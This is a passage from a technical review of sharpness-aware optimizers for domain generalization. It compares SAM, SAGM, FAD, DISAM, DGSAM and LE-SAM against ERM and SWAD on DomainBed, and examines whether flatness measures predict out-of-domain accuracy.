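### SAM's uneven record

Cha and colleagues tested SAM on DomainBed alongside SWAD. The table shows out-of-domain accuracy in per cent, with standard errors over three repetitions where available.

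| Dataset | ERM, published | ERM, rerun | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 84.2 | 85.8 ± 0.2 |
| VLCS | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 77.3 | 79.4 ± 0.1 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 67.6 | 69.6 ± 0.1 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 47.8 | 43.3 ± 0.7 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 44.0 | 44.3 ± 0.0 |
| Average | 63.3 | 64.2 | 64.5 |

SAM beats the published ERM baseline by 1.2 points but the rerun baseline by only 0.3. Most of the difference between the two baselines comes from DomainNet, where longer training raised ERM to within 0.3 points of SAM. SAM's clearest gains are on VLCS and OfficeHome, where it leads both baselines by about two points or more.

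On TerraIncognita, SAM scores 2.8 points below the published baseline, which has a standard error of 1.8 points, so this gap alone could be chance. SAM scores 4.5 points below the rerun baseline, which makes a real loss more likely. Nobody has clearly established why SAM does badly on these wildlife photos.

SAM's benefit is more consistent when training and test data are similar. In the PACS experiment with a held-out in-domain test set, SAM raised in-domain accuracy from 96.6% to 97.4%, removing almost a quarter of the errors. Out-of-domain accuracy rose only from 85.3% to 85.5%.

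Artificial distortions fall between these two cases. In *Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty*, SAM raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 95.3% to 95.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 74.1% to 75.8% on distorted versions of the same pictures. The gain on the distorted pictures is larger in points but removes only 7% of the errors, compared with 12% on the clean pictures.

### SAGM: the worst loss is not the same as sharpness

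Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Sharpness-Aware Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2023) that SAM's objective does not measure sharpness. SAM minimizes the perturbed loss R_p(θ) = R(θ + Δ*), which can be low because the surroundings are flat or because the minimum is deep. The gap h(θ) = R_p(θ) − R(θ) is a better measure of sharpness, since the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a local minimum is approximately 2h/ρ².

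Suppose minimum A has a loss of 0.10 and a curvature of 100, while minimum B has a loss of 0.50 and a curvature of 20. At a radius of 0.05, the loss rises by 0.125 around A and by 0.025 around B. The perturbed losses are 0.225 and 0.525, so A is better under SAM's objective even though it is five times as sharp.

Whether this is a mistake depends on how far a new domain moves the minimum. In this example, A has the lower loss for shifts of less than 0.1, and B has the lower loss only for larger shifts, which SAM's radius of 0.05 does not cover. The gap also can't serve as an objective by itself, because it is zero on any plateau, even one with high loss.

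GSAM, an earlier variant, minimizes both the perturbed loss and the gap. It splits the ordinary gradient into a part parallel to ∇R_p and a part perpendicular to it, then moves uphill along the perpendicular part. This narrows the gap partly by raising R itself, which Wang and colleagues consider counterproductive. Their own method, SAGM, aims to lower R, R_p and the gap together by minimizing

R(θ) + R_p(θ − α·∇R(θ)).

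A Taylor expansion turns this into R + R_p − α·(∇R_p · ∇R). The last term rewards gradients that point the same way, and when they do, one step can reduce all three quantities. But the inner product also grows with the gradients' length, so the term does not reward agreement alone.

Like SAM, SAGM computes two gradients at each step. The first, g, is the gradient at the original weights θ, and the second is the gradient at θ + (ρ/‖g‖ − α)·g. The optimizer uses their sum to update the weights. The radius ρ is 0.05, and α is either 0.001 or 0.0005.

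SAGM averages 66.1% on DomainBed, against 64.5% for SAM and 65.1% for GSAM. To test the matching term, Wang and colleagues also minimized R + R_p without it and reached 64.8%. The term therefore appears to add 1.3 points, a surprisingly large gain for such a small change to the update. If the gradient has length 1 and α is 0.001, the second gradient comes from a point 0.049 away from the current weights instead of 0.05. The difference becomes substantial only for much longer gradients, such as one of length 10, where the distance is 0.04.

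About two thirds of SAGM's lead over SAM comes from TerraIncognita, where SAGM scored 48.8% and SAM scored 43.3%. Minimizing R + R_p alone reached 46.4%, so adding the ordinary gradient back recovers much of the accuracy that SAM loses on that dataset.

SAGM also combined well with Mixstyle, data augmentation that mixes the visual styles of training images. On PACS, with less training data than in the main test, Mixstyle alone lowered out-of-domain accuracy from 85.3% to 83.9%. SAGM alone reached 86.2%, and adding Mixstyle raised this to 87.2%.

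### FAD and DISAM: slopes and differences between domains

FAD, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues published in 2023, combines two kinds of flatness. Zeroth-order flatness depends on how far the loss rises within a given radius of the current weights, as in SAM. First-order flatness depends on the largest gradient norm within that radius. The two can differ when the loss has many small ripples. For example, a loss of 0.01·sin(100w) never rises by more than 0.02, but its slope reaches 1. A gentle slope throughout the radius does limit the rise, because the loss can rise by at most the radius times the steepest slope.

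DISAM (2024) accounts for differences in loss between the source domains by incorporating the variance of the domain losses. SAM pools the domains before it computes the perturbation, so it doesn't distinguish a domain the network already fits well from one it still fits poorly. Two domains with losses of 0.1 and 0.9 have a variance of 0.16, whereas two with losses of 0.5 have the same mean but zero variance.

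In the comparison by Song and colleagues, FAD averages 65.3% on DomainBed and DISAM 65.9%. FAD is strong on PACS (88.2%) and DISAM on VLCS (79.9%). On TerraIncognita, FAD (45.7%) and DISAM (46.6%) both do better than SAM but worse than the rerun ERM (47.8%). Both are also slow, with a training step on PACS taking 0.38 seconds for FAD and 0.33 for DISAM, at least three times as long as for ERM.

### DGSAM and fake flat minima

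Song and colleagues find a more basic fault in SAM, which is that the loss pooled across domains can be flat at a point where each domain's own loss is sharp. They call such a point a fake flat minimum.

Opposed gradients can make the pooled loss flat even where each domain's loss is sharp, as in the earlier example with the losses 1 + θ and 1 − θ. If the two losses are 1 + 5w and 1 − 5w near w = 0, the pooled loss has a sharpness of 0 at a radius of 0.1, while each domain's loss can rise from 1 to 1.5, a sharpness of 0.5. SAM cannot detect this because the gradients, 5 and −5, cancel.

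Neither loss in the example has any curvature, so the fake flat region comes only from their opposed slopes. Two narrow valleys next to each other, such as 5|w + 0.2| and 5|w − 0.2|, can produce these slopes. Between the two valley floors, one loss rises exactly as fast as the other falls. Song and colleagues built a similar example with two weights, in which both ordinary training and SAM ended in the fake flat region.

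The pooled loss can also understate curvature, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the weights are at a minimum of every domain's loss, so all the slopes are zero. If domain 1 has a curvature of 100 along one direction, domain 2 has a curvature of 100 along a perpendicular direction, and both losses are otherwise flat, the mean loss has a curvature of 50 in both directions, half of each domain's maximum. With S domains all at a minimum, the maximum curvature of the pooled loss is at least 1/S of the sharpest domain's. Opposed slopes, by contrast, can cancel completely.

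Fake flat minima, where the domains' losses have large opposed slopes, are likely only when the network has not fitted some of the source data well. Loss cannot fall below zero, so a network that fits all the source data almost perfectly is near a minimum of every domain's loss at once, and each slope must be small.

DGSAM perturbs the weights once for each domain, one domain after another. A training step with S source domains works as follows:

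1. Draw a batch from each domain and put the domains in random order.
2. Compute the first domain's gradient at the current weights and move a distance ρ along it.
3. From the new point, compute the second domain's gradient and move ρ along that. Continue through all S domains.
4. At the final point, compute the first domain's gradient again, because its earlier gradient came from unperturbed weights.
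5. Return to the original weights and update them with the stored gradients: θ ← θ − η·(S/(S + 1))·Σⱼ gⱼ, where the sum runs over all S + 1 gradients.

DGSAM therefore computes S + 1 domain gradients, compared with S for ERM and 2S for SAM. With three source domains, as on PACS, that is 4 for DGSAM, 3 for ERM and 6 for SAM. DGSAM's measured time per step was 0.17 seconds, about halfway between ERM's and SAM's. The first domain counts twice in each update, but the random order evens this out over many steps.

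It is less clear whether this procedure fixes the problem that motivated it. If the slope in the example is a second weight b, the losses are 1 + bw and 1 − bw. At w = 0 and b = 5, a good method would reduce b to make both losses flatter. With ρ = 0.1, DGSAM follows the first domain's gradient to w = 0.1. This step raises the first loss but lowers the second, and DGSAM then measures the second domain's gradient there. The three gradients with respect to b are 0, −0.1 and approximately 0, so the update increases b and makes both domains sharper. Reversing the order gives the same result. Perturbing the weights separately for each domain from the starting point would instead give a gradient of 0.1 for both domains and reduce b.

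When the domains' gradients agree, however, the successive moves add up. The average distance at which DGSAM measures its gradients is then 1.5ρ with three source domains and 2.5ρ with five, compared with ρ for SAM's second gradient, so DGSAM acts much like SAM with a larger radius. But a larger radius probably does not fully explain DGSAM's results, because Song and colleagues tried radii from 0.001 to 0.2 on PACS and TerraIncognita and found DGSAM consistently better than SAM.

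The DGSAM experiments also suggest that exactly opposed slopes are not typical of real training. In the paper's two-weight example, DGSAM reached the region where both domains were flat. On DomainNet, with infographics as the target, the mean sharpness of the five source domains was 4.79 with SAM and 2.98 with DGSAM. Sharpness on the infographics was 70.59 with SAM and 42.46 with DGSAM. So DGSAM finds flatter solutions for the individual domains, but its success is not strong evidence that fake flat minima were the problem.

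DGSAM averaged 67.2% on DomainBed. On PACS, it beat ERM by about four points each on art, cartoons and sketches, but accuracy on photos fell from 97.2% to 96.9%. Song and colleagues argue that papers should report the spread of accuracy across target domains as well as the mean, since a high mean can hide a poor result on one domain. On PACS, the standard deviation across domains was 7.0 points for ERM and 5.2 for DGSAM.

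### Comparing the gains

The table lists the scores, with SWAD for comparison. All the scores are for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and the training times come from Song and colleagues.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average | Seconds per step, PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 85.8 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 64.5 | 0.22 |
| FAD | 88.2 | 78.9 | 69.2 | 45.7 | 44.4 | 65.3 | 0.38 |
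| DISAM | 87.1 | 79.9 | 70.3 | 46.6 | 45.4 | 65.9 | 0.33 |
| SAGM | 86.6 | 80.0 | 70.1 | 48.8 | 45.0 | 66.1 | 0.22 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 | 0.11 |
| DGSAM | 88.5 | 81.4 | 70.8 | 49.9 | 45.5 | 67.2 | 0.17 |
| DGSAM with SWAD | 88.7 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 51.1 | 47.1 | 67.8 | 0.17 |

The size of each gain depends on the baseline. Wang and colleagues compare SAGM with an ERM average of 63.9%, a mixture of published figures and a higher score for DomainNet. Song and colleagues use 63.8%. Their supplement lists two ERM results for OfficeHome, 66.5% and 67.6%, and the 67.0% in their main table is close to the mean of the two. Measured against the 64.2% that Cha and colleagues obtained when they reran ERM, the gains are smaller:

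| Method | ERM in the same comparison | Gain over it | Gain over the rerun ERM | Difference from SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 63.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −2.4 |
| FAD | 63.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| DISAM | 63.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 | −1.0 |
| SAGM | 63.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 | −0.8 |
| DGSAM | 63.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

The papers repeat each experiment three times, so we can estimate how large a difference could arise by chance. If the errors on the five datasets are independent, the standard error of the average is about 0.1 points for SWAD, 0.2 for SAGM and DGSAM, 0.3 for DISAM and 0.4 for FAD. By this estimate, the gains of SAGM and DGSAM over ERM are too large to be seed noise, but DGSAM's lead over SWAD and the order of FAD, DISAM and SAGM could be.

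The scores are uncertain not only because of random seeds, but also because most come from different papers with different hyperparameter searches. Even the two ERM baselines in the SWAD paper differ by 0.9 points. Song and colleagues searched three radii for DGSAM and took the results of most competing methods from earlier publications. The ranking could change if one group tuned every method equally.

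None of the four specialized optimizers outscores SWAD, a plain weight-averaging method that trains about as fast as ERM. Only DGSAM matches it, and DGSAM's steps take about 1.5 times as long. The simple moving average, at 66.5%, scores slightly higher than SAGM with about half the compute per step.

A sharpness-aware optimizer could still be worthwhile if it added to the gain from averaging. SAM did not, but DGSAM combined with SWAD reached 67.8% accuracy, 0.9 points above SWAD alone and 0.6 above DGSAM alone. The 0.9-point gain is several times the estimated standard error, and the combination beat SWAD on all five datasets. Compared with DGSAM alone, adding SWAD helped most on DomainNet (1.6 points) and TerraIncognita (1.2), but lowered accuracy on VLCS by 0.5.

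It is unclear whether the other three optimizers, FAD, DISAM and SAGM, work well with SWAD. Song and colleagues list FAD and DISAM only without SWAD. Wang and colleagues build on SWAD's theorem about flat minima but leave SWAD out of their main comparison, both as a competitor and as an addition to SAGM. They argue that SWAD does not steer training itself towards flatter minima. This would be a reason to expect SAGM and SWAD to complement each other, but the combination needs to be tested because SAM performed poorly with SWAD.

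### Fixing the loss instead of the radius

A more recent variant, LE-SAM, changes how far the optimizer looks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, start from the expansion of SAM's perturbed loss:

R_p ≈ R + ρ‖g‖ + ½·Δ*ᵀHΔ*.

Flatness concerns the last term, which contains the curvature, but the middle term is much larger for most of training. Only towards the end, when gradients are small, does curvature have a comparable influence. LE-SAM therefore fixes the amount σ by which the loss should rise to first order, and derives the radius from it at each step:

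ρ_t = σ/‖g‖.

With σ = 0.2, the radius is 0.05 for a gradient of length 4 and 0.4 for a gradient of length 0.5. If the curvature along the gradient is 10, it adds 0.0125 to the perturbed loss in the first case and 0.8 in the second. LE-SAM caps the radius because it could become very large near a minimum, and reduces σ to zero over the final epochs.

LE-SAM still penalizes the length of the gradient, although the paper argues that the middle term is now the constant σ and no longer affects training. SAM adds roughly ρ·Hg/‖g‖, the gradient of ρ‖g‖, to the ordinary gradient. With the new radius, the added term becomes σ·Hg/‖g‖², the gradient of σ·ln‖g‖. Because this penalty is logarithmic, reducing the length from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers it as much as reducing the length from 4 to 2, so the penalty stays strong when gradients are small.

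*Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* tests domain generalization in a harder setting than DomainBed, training the network on a single source domain and testing it on the others. It adds SAM and LE-SAM to ERM++, the improved form of ordinary training that includes weight averaging. The network is a ResNet-18, pretrained for PACS but trained from scratch for VLCS.

| Method | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|
| ERM++ | 54.8 | 50.8 |
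| ERM++ with SAM | 55.7 | 52.6 |
| ERM++ with LE-SAM | 57.9 | 53.5 |

On PACS, LE-SAM improved on ERM++ in all four experiments, by 0.9 to 6.3 points. On VLCS, most of its gain comes from the experiment labelled Caltech, where accuracy rose from 38.2% to 47.7%. SAM's entire gain on VLCS comes from the same experiment, and its accuracy fell slightly in the other three. The results have no standard errors, and training on one domain may vary more from run to run than training on three.

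If these runs kept the weight averaging in ERM++, they suggest that sharpness-aware training can improve results beyond averaging alone, contrary to SAM's result with SWAD. However, the two tests differ in network, datasets and number of source domains, so LE-SAM's scores cannot be ranked against those of SAGM or DGSAM.

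## Does measured flatness predict out-of-domain accuracy?

A method that seeks flat minima can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to flatness. The case for flat minima combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- Flatter networks are more accurate in-domain.
- Flatter networks are more accurate out-of-domain.
- Flatness causes the higher accuracy and does not merely accompany it.

Testing any of these claims requires a measure of flatness, and the most common measures have a serious flaw.

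### The rescaling objection

Studies on DomainBed measured sharpness by the average rise in loss when the weights move in random directions, by the trace of the Hessian or by its largest eigenvalue. SAM uses the largest rise in loss within a fixed radius. All four measures depend on the scale of the weights, so rescaling the weights can change the measured sharpness without changing the network's predictions. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, credit this objection to Dinh and colleagues (2017).

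The model f(x) = a·b·x shows that weights with the same accuracy can differ in flatness. Suppose that x = 1, the correct answer is 1 and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The weights (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, so they have the same accuracy on every domain. Wherever ab = 1, the Hessian has the rows (b², 1) and (1, a²). One eigenvalue is zero because the loss stays at zero along the curve ab = 1, so the other equals the trace, a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

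| Measure | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst rise in loss within a distance of 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Average rise in loss at a distance of 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 2 | 100.01 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian | 2 | 100.01 |
| Adaptive sharpness, worst case, radius 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Relative sharpness of the weight b | 1 | 1 |

The same trick works in real networks. Many use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Multiplying the weights entering such a unit by 10 and dividing the weights leaving it by 10 does not change the network's output.

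Adaptive sharpness avoids the problem by making each perturbation proportional to the weight it changes. Its worst-case version is

max R(θ + Δ) − R(θ) over all Δ with ‖Δ/|θ|‖ ≤ ρ,

where the division is weight by weight. In the toy model, the perturbed weights are a(1 + s) and b(1 + t), and their product, ab(1 + s)(1 + t), depends on the original weights only through ab. The average-case version draws the proportional changes at random.

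Relative sharpness multiplies the squared length of a layer's weights by the trace of the Hessian for that layer:

κ = ‖w‖² · tr(H).

For the weight b alone, this gives b²·a² = 1 in both cases. The measure has to be applied to each layer separately, because applying it to a and b together would give (a² + b²)², which is 4 for one pair of weights and about 10,002 for the other.

Neither measure is immune to changes in confidence. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derive an exact formula for the final layer of a common type of image network. For one picture, the trace of the Hessian is

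tr(H) = ‖φ‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where φ is the vector of features entering the layer and pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. With two classes, multiplying the final weights by 2.09 raises a confidence of 0.9 to 0.99 without changing the predicted class. The sum falls from 0.18 to 0.02, while the squared length of the weights grows 4.4 times, so relative sharpness falls by about half. The network now looks flatter, but its accuracy is the same on every domain.

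Logit normalization removes this effect. It divides the network's raw scores by their standard deviation across the classes before computing the loss, so scores of (2, 0) and (20, 0) give the same loss.

### Are flatter networks more accurate?

The broadest test of adaptive sharpness comes from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They took large groups of networks that share a design and a training set, measured the sharpness of each on 2,048 training pictures, and compared it with the error on ordinary and shifted test sets. Three of the groups are vision transformers:

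- 56 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet with different augmentation, weight decay and dropout;
- 54 networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet;
- 72 CLIP networks from the model soup study, including the original model.

They compared sharpness with error using Kendall's rank correlation τ, which is calculated from every pair of networks in a group. It is +1 if the sharper network in each pair always has the higher error and −1 if it always has the lower error, so positive values support the case for flatness. A value of −0.58 means that the sharper network had the lower error in 79% of pairs, excluding ties. If the networks were independent, values between about −0.2 and 0.2 could easily arise by chance in groups of this size.

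The table shows τ at the middle of the three radii tested for each measure. "Normalized" refers to logit normalization.

| Networks | Adaptive sharpness | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | worst case, normalized | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| | worst case | −0.42 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.41 | −0.45 |
| | average, normalized | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
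| | average | −0.44 | −0.28 | −0.32 | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| ImageNet-21k | worst case, normalized | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.44 |
| | worst case | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| | average, normalized | −0.12 | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| | average | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| CLIP | worst case, normalized | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| | worst case | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.58 | −0.51 |
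| | average, normalized | −0.21 | −0.02 | −0.27 | −0.06 | −0.21 |
| | average | 0.06 | −0.34 | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.37 |

On the four shifted test sets, 40 of the 48 correlations are negative, although many are close to zero. The main exception is normalized average-case sharpness for networks trained from scratch, where flatter networks tended to do better on every test set. But the same measure has slightly negative correlations for the ImageNet-21k group, so it is not reliable either.

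The sign of the correlation can also change with the radius, so a study that tested only one measure at one radius could have reported either sign. For the networks trained from scratch, average-case sharpness without normalization correlated with ImageNet error at −0.55 for the smallest radius and 0.13 for the largest.

The learning rate could produce the negative correlations between flatness and accuracy even if flatness had no effect of its own, so these correlations do not show that sharpness helps. Among the CLIP networks, higher learning rates during fine-tuning led to flatter solutions but also to more errors on several shifted test sets, probably because they altered CLIP's pretrained features more. A positive correlation in another set of networks could likewise come from the learning rate, if higher rates happen to improve accuracy there.

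This problem does not arise for models that differ only in their random seeds. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the sharpness of 50 such models, all copies of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies were about equally accurate in-domain, but their accuracy on one part of HANS ranged from 5% to 55%. HANS is a set of sentence pairs for which shortcuts such as counting shared words give the wrong answer. The copies that had avoided the shortcuts could not be identified by their flatness. Correlations with the error on HANS ranged from −0.24 to −0.07 for worst-case sharpness, and from −0.58 to 0.24 for average-case sharpness, depending on the part of HANS, the radius and the normalization.

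Earlier studies that favoured flatness mostly used small convolutional networks, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10. They kept only those with a training error of at most 1%, because sharpness reflects curvature best near a minimum. With non-adaptive sharpness measures, the ResNets had weak positive correlations, from 0.14 to 0.30 on normal images and from 0.04 to 0.24 on distorted ones, while the transformers' correlations were all negative on both.

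Among CIFAR-10 ResNets trained with the same augmentation and mixup settings, adaptive sharpness predicted in-domain error well. The relationship did not hold across networks with different settings, and it was less clear on distorted images. DomainBed results mostly come from a ResNet, so flatness may predict out-of-domain accuracy better there than for CLIP. But the CIFAR-10 networks were trained from random weights, and distorted images resemble the originals much more than sketches resemble photos.

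### Why the best measure depends on the data

A small model shows why there may be no single measure that works everywhere. Andriushchenko and colleagues study linear regression in which each coefficient βᵢ is the product of two weights, uᵢ and vᵢ. If the data are suitably standardized and the perturbations are scaled in a particular way, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ| and worst-case sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|.

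For example, the solutions (3, 0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) might fit the training data equally well. The sparse solution is flatter on average because its coefficients sum to 3 rather than 4.5, but the dense solution is flatter in the worst case because its largest coefficient is 1.5 rather than 3. The average is the better guide if only a few inputs matter, and the worst case is better if many inputs matter about equally. Ordinary adaptive sharpness scales the perturbations by the weights, which replaces the sum with the sum of squares. The sum of squares is 9 for the sparse solution and 6.75 for the dense one, so the dense solution is then flatter by both measures.

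Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 models on a problem whose coefficients were mostly zero, and the right sharpness measure had a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss. They knew which measure to use because they had designed the problem. In domain generalization, a developer knows neither the rule behind the data nor the target domain.

### Where flat-minimum methods help in-domain

Flatness has more support from comparisons of training methods than from comparisons of individual networks. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* tests SWA, SAM and a combination that averages the weights along a SAM run. It covers 42 tasks with images, language and graphs, but none in domain generalization. At least one of SWA and SAM improved on ordinary training in 39 of the 42 tasks.

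For one image network on CIFAR-100, flatter solutions were more accurate. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian fell from 673 with ordinary training to 265 with SWA, 237 with SAM and 117 with averaged SAM. Accuracy rose in the same order, from 80.9% to 82.6%, 82.8% and 83.2%.

The pattern was different for a graph network that summarizes Python code. SWA's solution was no flatter than the ordinary one, with a largest eigenvalue of 16.8 compared with 16.7, while SAM reduced the eigenvalue to 11.3. Yet SWA raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, more than SAM did on both network designs tested for this task. SWA gained 0.73 and 0.83 points, and SAM gained 0.36 and 0.57.

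A single measure of flatness can also miss how the loss varies around a solution. Along the line between SAM's solution and the ordinary one, the loss rose much faster on one side of SAM's solution than on the other. SWA's solution lay in a more even region than SAM's, although its largest eigenvalue on CIFAR-100 was higher. Averaging the weights from the SAM run moved the solution away from the steep side.

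Which method works depends on the task and the network:

- SAM performed best in seven of the ten language tasks, while SWA was never the best and improved only one of them.
- SWA improved ten of the twelve graph results, and SAM improved only four.
- For predicting citations between papers, SAM gained 1.32 points with one type of graph network and lost 0.31 with another. SWA lost 0.05 with the former and gained 1.15 with the latter.

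Two methods that both seek flat minima had very different effects, which suggests that flatness is not all that matters. However, the study measured eigenvalues on only two tasks, so the methods may have reached different degrees of flatness on the others.

The study reports a largest gain of 2.60 points and a worst loss of 0.30, but its results include a loss of 0.46 points for averaged SAM on a language task. Averaged SAM did better than the weaker of SWA and SAM in 39 of the 42 tasks, which makes it a fairly safe choice in-domain. But on DomainBed, combining SAM with SWAD lowered accuracy.

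The study closely examines one failure, in a network that predicts proteins' functions from a graph of their interactions. Along the lines between the ordinary solution and those of SWA and SAM, the training loss and the test loss reached their minima at very different points. The flat-minima argument assumes these minima are close together, so it gave little reason to expect flatness to help.

### When a shift acts like a change in the weights

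The argument for flatness out-of-domain is that a shifted input has the same effect as slightly different weights. This is exactly true for some shifts. Suppose a network's first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W, and the new domain changes every input from x to (I + A)x, where I is the identity matrix. Then

W(I + A)x = (W + WA)x,

so the shifted inputs have the same effect on the network as the original inputs with weights W + WA. Reducing the contrast of every picture by 10%, for example, is equivalent to reducing all the first-layer weights by 10%. The size of this perturbation is proportional to the weights, which is a good reason to prefer adaptive and relative measures.

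The equivalence is exact only for linear changes to the input. No single matrix turns photos into sketches, so each picture would need its own change in the weights. The shift also determines the direction of the perturbation, so a network can stay accurate under a particular shift despite being sharp in many directions, or fail because the shift follows one of its few steep directions.

*Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* connects inputs and weights in a formal bound. It divides the space of possible examples into K cells and defines ε as the largest difference in loss between a training example and any other example in the same cell. With n examples from each domain and losses between 0 and M, the target loss satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

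R_T(θ) ≤ R(θ) + M·d + 2ε + 3M·√[(2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ)) / n].

The distance d adds up the differences between the shares of source and target examples in each cell. If a shift moves examples only within their cells, d is zero, and ε limits how much the shift can hurt performance.

A second theorem sets an upper limit on ε that depends on relative sharpness. It applies to a network with one hidden layer of fixed random weights, where training changes only the output layer, and assumes that the loss varies smoothly within each cell. Under these conditions, a lower κ reduces the upper limit on ε and therefore the upper limit on the target loss. Unlike the SWAD bound, which only adds flatness and shift, this argument gives a reason why flatness should protect against small changes in the input.

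The number of cells does not have to grow with the size of the network, which is a clear advantage over the SWAD bound. But this bound is still too loose to be useful. The paper's synthetic experiment uses K = 1,000 and n = 500. If M is 1, the loss cannot exceed 1, but the last term alone is about 5. Reducing that term to 1 would take about 12,500 examples, far fewer than the 53 million calculated earlier for SWAD.

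Large shifts remain a problem however much data there is. For a shift from photos to sketches, the bound exceeds 1 whatever the cell size. If the cells are small, photos and sketches fall into different cells and d reaches its maximum of 2. If the cells are large enough to hold both, ε can be close to 1.

The paper supports its theory with two experiments. One uses ridge regression, which penalizes large weights with strength β, and creates a shift by rotating the correct weights away from those used in training. Stronger penalties gave lower relative sharpness and a smaller rise in loss under the shift. But the trace of the Hessian in this model increases with β, so the better solutions were sharper by that measure, and relative sharpness fell only because the weights shrank.

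Smaller weights can help here simply because they bring the predictions closer to zero. Suppose the correct weights form a vector of length 1 and the model learns c times that vector. Up to a constant factor, the model's loss is (1 − c)² in-domain and (1 + c)² in a domain where the correct weights point the opposite way.

| Model | In-domain loss | Loss after a complete reversal |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 0 | 4 |
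| c = 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| c = 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model with c = 0, which always predicts zero, has a relative sharpness of zero and the lowest loss after a reversal, but it has learned nothing. Low sharpness and a small loss under shift can therefore both come from weak predictions.

The other experiment trained small networks on RotatedMNIST, the second artificial dataset in DomainBed, where each domain shows handwritten digits at a different angle. It compared ERM, SWAD and two other methods with six seeds each. Solutions with lower relative sharpness tended to be more accurate on the unseen angle. Rotating a picture is approximately a linear operation on its pixels, so this is a favourable case for the theory. Pooling the four methods' results also required aligning their sharpness scales, which leaves some doubt about comparisons between them.

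### What the flattest solutions guarantee

Rescaling can make a network arbitrarily sharp, but not arbitrarily flat. In the toy model, a² + b² is at least 2|ab|, so any weights that compute f(x) = x have a trace of at least 2. Vardhan and colleagues use this kind of limit to find out when flatness is still informative.

One theoretical result covers two-layer networks that fit their training data perfectly. The inputs are Gaussian, there are as many training examples as input dimensions, and the correct answer depends on only a few directions in the input. Some of these networks learn the wrong directions and predict new data badly. For a certain class of these badly predicting networks, even after the most favourable rescaling, the trace exceeds the smallest achievable trace by a factor of at least about n^(c/(c+1)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of training examples,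 and c depends on the activation function and is 1 for ReLU. With ReLU and 10,000 examples, the factor is at least about 100.

Vardhan and colleagues also prove that, for a narrower class of problems, every network whose trace is within a constant factor of the smallest predicts new data well. This requires that the labels have little noise and that the network can closely represent the true rule. The theorem does not imply that the flatter of two arbitrary networks is better, a comparison that is meaningless when rescaling can reverse which one is flatter. The guarantee also depends on the data, because other researchers have constructed flattest solutions that predict new data poorly when inputs are restricted to a few discrete values.

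The result concerns new data from the training distribution. It supports the in-domain claim theoretically in a special case but does not settle the out-of-domain claim.

In recent work, Taleghani and colleagues adapt relative flatness to convolutional networks and report that it has a strong positive correlation with in-domain generalization on standard image datasets. They also find that training the final layer on top of a frozen pretrained network can cause a sudden rise in sharpness, which they attribute to a mismatch between the pretrained features and the new task. Their results differ from those of Andriushchenko and colleagues, but the two studies also used different networks and measures.

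### Changing flatness alone

Rescaling changes raw flatness and nothing else, and accuracy stays exactly the same. The trace of the Hessian therefore cannot affect accuracy on its own. It is still unknown whether a measure unaffected by rescaling and confidence, such as normalized adaptive sharpness, has a causal effect.

To test whether flatness causes better out-of-domain accuracy, researchers could fine-tune many networks from the same pretrained weights, with the same learning rate and batch order, and add a penalty that raises or lowers sharpness by different amounts. They would have to compare networks with equal in-domain accuracy, confidence and distance from the pretrained weights, since each can affect accuracy on a new domain. They would also need a control penalty that disturbs training just as much without changing sharpness. If flatness is the cause, out-of-domain accuracy should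 rise as sharpness falls, across several target domains and measures of sharpness.

Comparisons of SAM with ordinary training do not meet these conditions. SAM also penalizes the length of the gradient and may make a network's features less varied. On OfficeHome, SAM found solutions about as flat as those from weight averaging, but they were less accurate. This shows that flatness is not sufficient for out-of-domain accuracy, but not that it has no effect.

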